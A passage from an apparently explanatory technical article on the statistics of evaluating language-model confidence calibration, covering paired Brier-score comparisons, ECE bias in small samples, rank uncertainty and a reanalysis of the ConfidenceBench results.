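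The design effect gives the same result if each question counts as a source and its repeated answers as the items within it. The correlation is then 0.7, and three runs have a design effect of $1+2\times0.7=2.4$, so the 900 answers are equivalent to 375 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is much too small. The simplest correct method is to average $d$ over the runs for each question and calculate the standard error from the 300 averages. Each confidence must stay paired with the answer it refers to, because comparing the average confidence with the correctness of a majority vote would test something else.

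### Why the spread between runs is not enough

Some studies, like the one with 47 trick questions described earlier, report the standard deviation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this captures only answer noise. In the invented study, the standard deviation between runs would be about 1.2 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives an error of 0.7 points for the average of three runs, but the standard error of that average as an estimate for the target population is 1.9 points. ConfidenceBench's error bars, discussed in a later section, also come from repeated runs.

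The spread between the overall scores of a few runs is a poor estimate even of answer noise. Wang suggests calculating the variance between answers to each question, averaging over the questions and dividing by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The question-level method requires random variation between runs to be independent from question to question.

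The share of answer noise differs between models and tasks, so the 30% in the example is only an assumption. On a programming test, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated answers to the same problem. Answer noise therefore made up 5% to 41% of the variance, and unlimited reruns would narrow the intervals by 3% to 23%. For mathematics problems, figures in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) imply an average answer noise in correctness of 0.024 to 0.054 for three open models, compared with 0.048 for 30% of the invented study's variance. These figures cover only correctness, and a calibration study also has to include the variation in stated confidence.

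Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, to remove answer noise. In the earlier example of evenly spread chances of success, now with true-or-false questions, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. At zero temperature the model always picks its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and reruns can no longer reduce it. Wang also found, in real results on a programming test, that a lower temperature changed the split between the two kinds of noise but left the total about the same.

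### How many runs to pay for

Reruns are still worthwhile when questions are expensive and answers are cheap. If a new question costs $c_Q$ and each answer $c_A$, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from about

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_Q}{c_A}\times\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_Q^2}}$$

answers per question. If writing and checking a question costs 100 times as much as an answer, and answer noise is 30% of the variance, $K$ is between 6 and 7. The budget for 300 questions with one answer each would also pay for about 286 questions with six answers each, and the standard error would fall from 2.1 to 1.9 points. If a question costs only as much as an answer, as when drawing from a large public benchmark, it is better to ask each one once and take more of them.

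Repeated answers can also show what the stated confidence refers to. Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in one particular answer from confidence that the model will solve the question. If the model solves question $i$ in a share $\mu_i$ of attempts and always states the same confidence $s_i$, the expected Brier score given earlier includes answer noise of $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, which a single confidence for the whole question cannot remove. A study of how likely the model is to solve a question can estimate $\mu_i$ from several runs and compare it with $s_i$ directly. However, with five runs the estimate still contains a fifth of the answer noise, so its squared difference from $s_i$ is too large on average.

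Repeated runs also miss some sources of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from the judges' own inconsistency. Repeated scoring can reduce the effect of this inconsistency, but it does not show how the result depends on the choice of judge or the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied both in tests of AI judges and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If a calibration study has money for three runs, using three reasonable wordings of the request for confidence may be more informative than repeating one wording three times, although the result then describes the average over those wordings.

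## Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose a second model answers the same 300 questions in the invented study and gets a Brier score of 0.141, compared with 0.161 for the first. Lower scores are better, so the second model is ahead by 0.020. Chance could produce a difference of that size, so the difference needs its own confidence interval. Because both models answered the same questions, researchers can calculate this interval from the differences on individual questions, which usually makes it narrower than if they treated the two scores as independent.

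### Paired differences in Brier score

Let $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ be the squared errors of the first and second model on question $i$, and let $D_i=s_i^A-s_i^B$. The average of $D_i$ is the difference in Brier score, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of } D_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

If both models give a wrong answer with 95% confidence, each has a squared error of 0.9025 and the difference is zero. That question adds a lot of noise to each model's own score but none to the comparison. In general,

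$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\operatorname{Var}(s^A)+\operatorname{Var}(s^B)-2\rho\,\operatorname{sd}(s^A)\operatorname{sd}(s^B),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The more the models agree on which questions are hard, the more noise cancels.

The first model's per-question scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the second model's scores have the same standard deviation and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.7, the paired standard error is 0.011 and the difference in mean score is 0.020 ± 0.022. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would widen the interval to ± 0.040. Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish that the second model is better.

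The same method works for the calibration gap if each question's confidence minus its outcome replaces the squared error. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models' gaps takes about 1,000 questions if the errors are uncorrelated and about 500 if their correlation is 0.5. If several questions share a source, the clustered standard error should be calculated from the paired differences.

### How many questions a difference of 0.02 requires

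The planning formula for 80% power uses the variance of the paired difference:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times 2\times 0.25^2\,(1-\rho)}{0.02^2}.$$

If the models' scores are uncorrelated, this works out to about 2,450 questions per model. At a correlation of 0.7, about 735 shared questions are enough. The table also shows what a study of 300 questions could achieve.

| Correlation | Questions to detect a difference of 0.02 | Half-width with 300 questions | Smallest difference detectable with 300 |
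|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,450 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 1,230 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 735 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 245 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

The correlation is higher when the models are more alike. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) compared forecasts of computer-game matches and found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.944 between two versions of its own model, about 0.7 between its model and the betting market, and 0.59 between its model and an older method.

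*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the accuracy of 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. If Brier scores behave similarly, a correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for an ordinary pair of models, and detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 1,140 questions. Estimating the correlation from a pilot requires marked answers.

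Kotawala also warns against calculating the number of questions from the variance of only one model's score and then multiplying by $1-\rho$. This gives half the number needed, because the difference between two scores contains the noise of both models. In the example above, it would give about 370 questions instead of 735.

### Why ECE rankings mislead in small samples

ECE is a poor basis for ranking models in a small study because its chance level depends on the confidences each model gives. Take a calibrated model that answers every question with 95% confidence. All its answers fall in one bin, so with 300 questions its chance-level ECE is

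$$0.80\times\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{300}},$$

or about 1.0 point. A calibrated model with the invented study's six levels has a chance level of 4.0 points. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the constant model would have the lower ECE in about 98% of samples.

A miscalibrated model can even have the same average ECE as a calibrated one. If the constant model were right only 91% of the time, its ECE would average 4.0 points, the same as the calibrated model with six levels.

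Bias distorts a comparison less if it affects all the models equally. *V-ECE* ranked eight models on each of 22 datasets by their true and estimated calibration errors. For one type of error, two estimators that tend to overestimate had average rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.62 for the paper's own cross-validated method. ECE rankings are therefore more trustworthy when the models' confidences are spread similarly. Researchers can check this before marking any answers, because the chance level depends only on the stated confidences and the number of questions.

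### Constant confidence

A larger sample removes the chance error but not the weakness noted earlier, that constant confidence equal to a model's accuracy has an ECE of zero. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The chance of success varied evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. They compared a constant confidence of 50% with a confidence equal to each question's true chance of success:

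| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The question's true chance of success | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.50 means the confidences do not separate right from wrong answers at all. The more useful confidences get a better Brier score and AUROC, while the useless ones get a slightly better ECE.

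Training can produce a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for good calibration. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few common confidence values without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A comparison of the model before and after training should include the Brier score or AUROC as well as ECE.

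### The joint bootstrap and each model's own chance level

AUROC and ECE are not averages of per-question scores, so the paired standard error does not apply to them. The usual alternative is a joint bootstrap. Researchers draw 300 questions with replacement from the original 300, keep both models' answers to each one, recalculate the measure for each model, and take the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. Drawing the questions separately for each model would lose the benefit of pairing.

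The joint bootstrap works for Brier scores and AUROC, but for ECE it doesn't correct for the different values the two models would get by chance even if both were perfectly calibrated. Suppose the constant model gets 282 of 300 answers right, giving it an ECE of 1.0 point, and the first model's ECE is 4.5 points. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 to 9 points. The interval excludes zero, so the constant model appears better calibrated, but neither ECE is unusual for a calibrated model.

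Researchers can instead simulate each model's chance level from its stated confidences, as described earlier. Two calibrated models with these confidences would differ in ECE by 3.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the observed difference of 3.5 points is typical. A table of models should show the chance level beside each ECE, such as "4.5 (chance 4.0)" and "1.0 (chance 1.0)".

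This simulation tests whether both models could be calibrated. If either is not, the simulation gives a biased estimate of how much they differ, because subtracting the chance level overcorrects for a badly calibrated model. The paired Brier score and the signed gap are better measures of the size of the difference.

### Six models and 54 questions about birds

*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026), a small study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, had both too few questions and a misleading ECE. DanRKAlex asked six models 54 questions about how many members various genera, families and orders of birds have. For each question, the models gave a middle estimate and 10th and 90th percentiles. The correct answers came from a standard world list of birds, which changes as biologists split and merge species, so some uncertainty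 was appropriate.

DanRKAlex describes the test as underpowered. A rough estimate before the study was that separating Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus would take about 1,000 items. After seeing the results, DanRKAlex estimated that separating Claude Sonnet 5 from Opus would take over 3,000, but cautioned that this was only an estimate.

That caution is justified. If the figure of 3,000 assumes 80% power, the observed difference on 54 items was only about 0.4 standard errors. The true difference could be large enough to detect with about 80 items, or it could be zero, and then no number would be enough. The items also belong to a hierarchy, so errors about a genus and its family may be related. The 54 items may therefore contain less information than 54 independent questions.

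By ECE, GPT-4o was the best calibrated of the six models, though it was not among the strongest on the study's other measures. DanRKAlex attributes this to a flat confidence that happened to match a flat accuracy. In another comparison, Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated, so varied confidence doesn't guarantee good calibration.

The study also checked for answers that implied a genus has more species than the family that contains it. Such an answer is wrong whatever the true counts are. The study found only two, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. Checks like this can expose definite errors even in a small study, but two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such errors occur.

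### Models with different accuracy

If two models always state 100% confidence and one gets 90% right and the other 70%, their ECEs are 10 and 30 points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that comparing models by ECE therefore rewards accuracy instead of better confidence. In 40 comparisons of two models on a dataset, they found that the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (a correlation of −0.67).

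They propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- Compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This kept a median of 78% of the questions in their experiments.
- Reweight the stronger model's right and wrong answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's.
- Have both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of the answers that each of them gave.

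These controls often changed which model looked better calibrated. Yang and colleagues counted 265 such reversals across their datasets, models and measures.

However, a reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose one model always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, and another always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the questions are reweighted so that the first model's accuracy falls to 60%, its confidence stays at 80%, so its ECE rises to 20 points and it looks far worse than the second. If the models' errors are independent, both have an accuracy of about 86% on the questions that they both get right or both get wrong. Their ECEs on those questions are about 6 and 26 points, which makes the second model look far worse.

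Selecting or weighting answers by whether they are correct changes the accuracy that the confidences should match. Yang and colleagues advise reading the three comparisons together, because if they disagree, the conclusion depends on the method. The ordinary gap between confidence and accuracy is still the relevant figure for someone who wants to rely on the stated confidences, and a model with a smaller gap is better calibrated.

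The controlled comparisons are more useful for learning how each model's confidence behaves. A simple one compares the models' mean confidence on the questions both got wrong, where lower is better. With 40 such questions, if the differences between the two models' confidences on each question have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the mean difference is 1.9 points, so this comparison is feasible even in a small study.

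Accuracy also affects the Brier score, and a less accurate model can sometimes score better. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested calibration in several languages and found that a Llama 3 model had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.42) but nearly its best Brier score outside English (0.196). A model that is almost always wrong at about 42% confidence would produce similar numbers. Its Brier score would be about 0.18, better than the 0.25 of a calibrated model that is right half the time. The paper advises against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance.

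The remedy is to report accuracy and the signed gap next to the Brier score. Evaluators can also report how much each model's Brier score improves on the score from a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy. This improvement was 0.013 for the first invented model. Comparing the improvements would help show whether the second model's overall score is better simply because it answers more questions correctly.

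### Refusals and unparseable answers

Marking refusals as wrong can improve a model's Brier score enough to decide a comparison. Suppose a copy of the first invented model declines a random 20% of the questions, with 0% confidence on each. Each refusal has a squared error of zero, so the Brier score falls from 0.161 to 0.129. This improvement of 0.032 is larger than the second model's lead of 0.020.

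Researchers should report each model's refusal rate separately and compare confidence on the questions that both models answered. If users prefer no answer to a wrong one, the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions measure the benefit of refusing better than the Brier score does.

A program may also be unable to find a confidence in a model's response. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models with five versions of each prompt and 500 examples per combination. When the prompt was paraphrased, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of cases on three of the five datasets. On most of the other combinations, it did so at least 80% of the time. An average over all prompt versions would have hidden this failure.

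Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore report the share of readable confidences for every combination and leave out combinations below 80%. But even a much smaller loss can make a close comparison inconclusive. Suppose the second invented model has a Brier score of 0.141 on 270 questions and no readable confidence on the other 30. Each missing squared error could be from 0 to 1, so the score on all 300 is between 0.127 and 0.227.

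These extremes are unlikely, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on assuming that the missing answers resemble the rest. The best remedy is to recover the missing answers, either by improving the program that reads the responses or by asking for confidence again under a rule that applies to all models. If values are still missing, researchers should check whether plausible scores for those questions would change the ranking.

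### Questions that every model answered

Many comparisons keep only the questions with a usable answer from every model, as Michael and colleagues did with their logic puzzles. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) did the same for PopQA, a set of trivia questions. It compared models from five providers on the 466 questions available for all five, fewer than it had for the individual providers.

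Keeping only the questions that every model answered makes pairing possible, but more questions are lost as models are added. If each of six models fails to answer a random 5% of the questions, only about 220 of 300 remain. One unreliable model can remove many questions from everyone's results, and if it tends to fail on hard questions, the remaining set is too easy for all of them.

Comparing two models at a time keeps more data, about 271 questions per pair in this example. But each pair then has a slightly different set of questions, so the results may not fit a single ranking. A study can use the pairwise sets for its main comparisons and the fully shared set for an overall table. It should also report accuracy and mean confidence on the excluded questions for the models that answered them. If accuracy is much lower on those questions, the overall table covers an easier population of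 questions than the study set out to test.

### Changed prompts

A ranking may depend on the wording of the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive text from negative, Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 50 percentage points between its best and worst prompt versions, and Phi-4-mini's by 8. If accuracy changes this much and confidence does not change with it, a single prompt can make one model look far more overconfident than another.

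Stated confidence may vary less. Xia and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instruction to answer a question and found that the standard deviation in confidence between wordings averaged only 1 to 2 points on two question sets. However, the wordings were close variants, and the researchers compared confidences only when the answers were equivalent.

The scoring program also has to suit the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of each response. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. Searching the same responses for the final answer raised it to about 76%. If one model reasons first and another answers directly, this kind of scoring error could make the first look extremely overconfident.

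The remedy is to choose several reasonable wordings in advance and give every wording to every model. For each question, researchers average each model's squared errors over the wordings, then calculate the paired differences from these averages. They should also report whether the ranking changes between wordings, and keep the full responses so that others can mark them again.

Averaging the confidences themselves across prompts creates a new predictor. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested this on models that judge whether images are safe. Averaging significantly reduced ECE in 12 of 14 cases compared with a single selected prompt, and increased it in the other two. A comparison should not use averaged confidences for one model and a single prompt for another.

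### Correcting for many pairs

Comparing six models in pairs takes 15 tests, and 15 tests at the 5% level will often produce a false difference. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below $0.05/15$, or 0.0033, for each pair. At a correlation of 0.7, the correction raises the number of shared questions needed to detect a difference of 0.02 from about 735 to about 1,340.

Holm's method gives the same protection against any false finding and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/15$, the next with $0.05/14$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the differences a study reports, which suits a first search for pairs worth testing again.

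The required sample grows slowly, even with many pairs of models to compare. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 respondents per model, correcting for multiple comparisons raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after correction would take about three times as many respondents. Still, naming a few comparisons in advance reduces the required sample. Testing five new models only against the current one takes five tests, instead of 15 for all pairs.

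In a small study, the choice of test can also affect whether a difference looks significant. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared the Brier scores of five systems on 94 forecasting questions. A paired bootstrap gave intervals that excluded zero for three of the ten pairs, while paired t-tests gave p-values of about 0.08 for the same three. None was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Researchers should choose the test in advance so that they can't pick whichever one gives a significant result.

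### Reporting ranks with uncertainty

Large leaderboards also contain ranks that the data do not support. *evalci* reanalysed the accuracy of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight differences between neighbouring ranks were not significant. The results for individual questions were not public, so the analysis could not use pairing, which might have found more significant differences.

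Kotawala did have paired results for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with 12,032 questions. He divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed to detect the observed difference with 80% power, and calls a difference unresolved if this ratio is below 1. Four of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were unresolved. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 is stricter than requiring significance at the 5% level, since a difference with a p-value of 0.05 has a ratio of about one half. For the two invented models, the ratio is $300/735$, or 0.41.

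Treating the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters raised the count to six of nine. But subjects are categories, so Qiu's objection to treating categories as sources applies if the target population has the same fixed mix of subjects. In that case, the count of four is more relevant.

The joint bootstrap can express the uncertainty of a whole ranking. In each resample of the questions, researchers rank all the models and record their positions. Suppose a third model joins the two invented ones with a Brier score of 0.166, and every pair has a correlation of 0.7. The positions would be roughly as follows:

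| Model | Brier score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.141 | 95% | 4% | under 1% |
| First model | 0.161 | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Third model | 0.166 | 1% | 32% | 67% |

The second model leads in 95% of the resamples, but the paired interval for its lead over the first model includes zero. These results are consistent because the bootstrap percentage counts error in only one direction, while the interval allows for both. A lead over one rival in 96% of resamples corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The percentages also start from the observed scores, which tend to overstate how good the top-scoring model is. They measure how stable the ranking is rather than the probability that the leader is truly best.

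If questions share sources, the bootstrap should resample whole sources. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) resampled 200 groups of related comparisons for four models that propose research ideas. The intervals were 11% to 27% wider than with resampling of individual comparisons, but the order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, which strongly supports the ranking. By comparison, the invented models' full order would hold in only about 64% of resamples.

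A table can give a range of plausible ranks, such as "1 to 2", beside each model's score, and group models whose scores cannot be reliably told apart. Miller recommends that papers also publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models, so that readers can test the difference between whichever two models they care about.

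## Checking a published study of 200 questions

ConfidenceBench, the private question set mentioned earlier, is a good example to check because its paper, published in July 2026, includes a full table of results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wanted a test of stated confidence that works on any model, including those whose internal probabilities are not available. Their 200 multiple-choice questions have four options each and fall into four categories of 50: spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and "unknowable" questions. Fifteen models answered the whole set three times, and one human tester answered it once. In the prompt, the researchers ask for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the letter is correct, and explain that 25 means a random guess.

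The main measure is the Brier score. These are the main rows of the results, with the standard deviation between the three runs after each Brier score:

| Model | Responses, excluding refusals | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 600 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 600 | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 200 | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
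| GPT-5 Standard | 577 | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 488 | 0.133 ± 0.021 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 | 0.145 ± 0.001 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 600 | 0.149 ± 0.006 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 600 | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 591 | 0.213 ± 0.011 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 600 | 0.251 ± 0.002 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
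| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 600 | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the best scores and easily beat random guessing, that Flash-Lite is severely miscalibrated, and that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. They also point out that several models score worse than a random guesser who admits to guessing.

### What the error bars leave out

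The 600 responses come from 200 questions, and the error bars cover only the variation between runs, not the choice of questions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 got 149 out of 200 right in each of the three runs, so its error bar for accuracy has zero length. But the Wilson interval for 149 out of 200 is 68% to 80%.

Simulations can be used to estimate the missing noise in the Brier scores. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated perfect predictions for 300 cases at a time. 95% of the scores were between 0.144 and 0.190 when the median was 0.167, and between 0.037 and 0.074 in another setting where the median was 0.054. A score of 0.103 falls between these medians, and 200 questions give a wider range than 300, so its 95% interval should be roughly ±0.025, compared with the published error bar of ±0.006 for Opus 4.6.

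Three runs are still useful, particularly for comparing models. Wang found that when two language models answer the same questions, variation in their answers from run to run usually adds more noise to the difference between them than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a difference in accuracy typically has to reach about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing, but only 2 to 4 points if it pairs the answers and averages them over many runs. ConfidenceBench collected the data for such an analysis, but its error bars describe each model separately.

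### Whether Opus 4.6 is ahead of GPT-5 Standard

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5 Standard by 0.014. A paired test needs the differences between the two models' squared errors on each question, and these are private. An assumption has to stand in for them: suppose the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.19. The standard error is then

$$\frac{0.19}{\sqrt{200}}=0.013,$$

so the lead is about one standard error, with an interval from −0.012 to +0.040. Under the same assumption, detecting a true difference of 0.014 with 80% power would take about 1,450 questions.

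The value of 0.19 is plausible. Hoessly's simulations imply a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the squared errors of one predictor with a Brier score near 0.10. Wang found that for accuracy, the paired difference between two models usually has about the same variance as one model's own score. If Brier scores behave similarly, the paired differences would also have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging over three runs could lower the standard deviation, but the lead would be significant only if it fell below about 0.10.

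Correcting for the 14 comparisons between Opus 4.6 and the other models increases the half-width from 0.026 to 0.039. Opus 4.6, the leader, would then be statistically indistinguishable from six other models, down to GPT-5 Low with a score of 0.141. The order of these seven models in the table is weak evidence about which is best.

The result for Flash-Lite needs no assumption about the private data. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so if their average is $b$, their variance cannot exceed $b(1-b)$. This gives an upper limit for the standard error of any Brier score:

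$$\text{SE}\le\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is at most 0.034 for Flash-Lite and 0.022 for Opus 4.6. The standard error of their difference is therefore at most 0.056, even if the two models' errors were perfectly negatively correlated. The observed difference, 0.264, is more than four times as large. Flash-Lite also has an ECE of 34 points and an accuracy of 55%, so its mean confidence was about 90% if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

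### The random baseline

Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues sensibly use this as a baseline, since a model with a higher score would do better to guess at random and state 25%. By the limit above, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both at least 3.9 standard errors better than the baseline.

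Five models score worse than the baseline. For Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite, the difference is more than two standard errors even in the worst case. Opus 4.1 is worse by less than 0.004, which chance could easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are in between, and determining whether chance explains their differences would require the per-question data.

A score above 0.1875 does not prove poor calibration, because a calibrated model that is right half the time can score 0.25. Hoessly makes a related point about comparing scores between datasets, using a simulation where the true chances were mostly in the middle of the range and perfect predictions had a median score of 0.200.

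It is fairer to compare each model with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy, as suggested earlier. For Opus 4.1, the constant scores 0.220. The model's actual score of 0.191 is better, which suggests that its confidences carry some information about which answers are correct. For Sonnet 4, the constant scores 0.244, slightly better than the model's actual 0.251.

### Accuracy and calibration

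Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate model. Opus 4.6 has the lowest Brier score, but its score is equal to Gemini 3.1 Pro's to three decimals. Hoessly also lists as a common misconception the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration.

GPT-5 Standard has the lowest ECE of the 15 models, at 6.7 points, and Opus 4.6 has 6.9. Chance alone can produce values close to these. A calibrated model with the same spread of confidence as in the invented 300-question study would have a chance-level ECE of about 4.9 points with 200 answers, and about one such model in 20 would reach 8 points. Averaging the ECE of three runs does not remove this upward bias.

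The paper's smoothed ECE supports ranking Opus 4.6 above Gemini 3.1 Pro on calibration more strongly than its ordinary ECE does. Opus's smoothed ECE is 5.6 points lower (5.9 against 11.5), but the ordinary ECEs differ by only 1.7 points, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure.

Other rows are good evidence that accuracy and confidence can diverge, though the example at the top of the table does not establish it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same accuracy, 69.4% and 69.0%, but their Brier scores are 0.213 and 0.145. That difference of 0.068 is about five standard errors if the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.19, and more than three if the standard deviation is 0.30.

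The table doesn't include a signed calibration gap, so it shows that Opus 4.5's confidences were off by 14 points on average, but not whether the model was overconfident.

### One human tester

The human tester has the lowest ECE in the table, 5.3 points. If the tester's confidences were spread like those in the invented study, a perfectly calibrated tester would get an ECE of about 4.9 points by chance, so the human tester could be perfectly calibrated. Opus 4.6's ECE is only 1.6 points higher, which is too small a difference to show that the tester is better calibrated.

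An earlier version of the benchmark, *Confidence Bench*, had 100 questions and also used a human tester. It described human performance as "far ahead" of all three models tested. The person scored 397 points, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. A correct answer at maximum confidence earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100, so maximum confidence had a positive expected score only for answers with more than a 91% chance of being right. The Brier score is a clear improvement because it rewards stating the true probability at every level. On the new version, two models have slightly better Brier scores than the tester.

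Neither result is strong evidence about people in general, because the 200 answers reduce the uncertainty about this tester but don't show how much people differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. These details matter here. For example, a calculator would make the mathematics questions much easier, and a copy of the book would do the same for word lookup.

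### What the unknowable questions measure

One sample question from the earlier version asks whether green, red, blue or yellow featured in a painting in the entrance hall of a particular flat in Madrid on a particular day. Unlike a question about an event that never happened, it has a correct answer, but the model has no way to find it. A calibrated model should pick any option and state about 25%. This category is useful because it tests whether a model recognises that it is guessing, but the test is easier because the prompt includes the number to give for a guess.

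The human tester got 14 of these 50 questions right (28%), with a Wilson interval of about 17% to 42%. This result is consistent with pure guessing, but also with questions that are easier to guess than they should be. Detecting a true success rate of 35% against an expected 25% with 80% power would take about 156 questions in this category.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 82.7% means 496 correct responses out of 600. Even if it got all 450 responses in the other three categories right, it must have got at least 46 of the 150 unknowable ones right, or 31%. That could easily be luck. But if it got one in twenty of the other responses wrong, its success rate on the unknowable ones was about 46%, which would be very unlikely for a random guesser. Its accuracy in each category would show whether luck is a plausible explanation.

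Models are often good at guessing the answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown neither the image nor the question scored 51% on a visual test with ten options.

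The sample mathematics question from *Confidence Bench* has a shortcut of this kind. The task is to multiply the third decimal digit of the square root of 867 by the square root of 456, then round the result. The options are 83, 84, 85 and 88. The square root of 456 is about 21.35, and multiplying it by 3, 4 or 5 gives 64, 85 or 107 after rounding, so 85 is the only option that a single digit can produce. A model can therefore find the answer without working out the first square root. This question is not in the private set, whose questions may be better.

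Researchers can check for shortcuts by hiding the questions, as Balepur and colleagues did. *BenchMarker* (2026) adds a step in which the model also guesses the hidden question. If it guesses correctly, it may have solved the intended problem instead of exploiting a flaw in the options. For unknowable questions, a simpler remedy is to choose the correct option at random, such as by asking which of four cards somebody drew. The chance of success is then exactly 25%, so researchers can score the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and 25%.

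That would also remove a lot of noise. If a model always states 25% confidence and makes the same guesses in every run, luck on the 50 unknowable questions alone moves its total Brier score by up to about 0.015 in either direction in 95% of samples. If two such models guess independently, luck can make their totals differ by up to 0.021, which is more than Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5 Standard.

### Equal weights for the four categories

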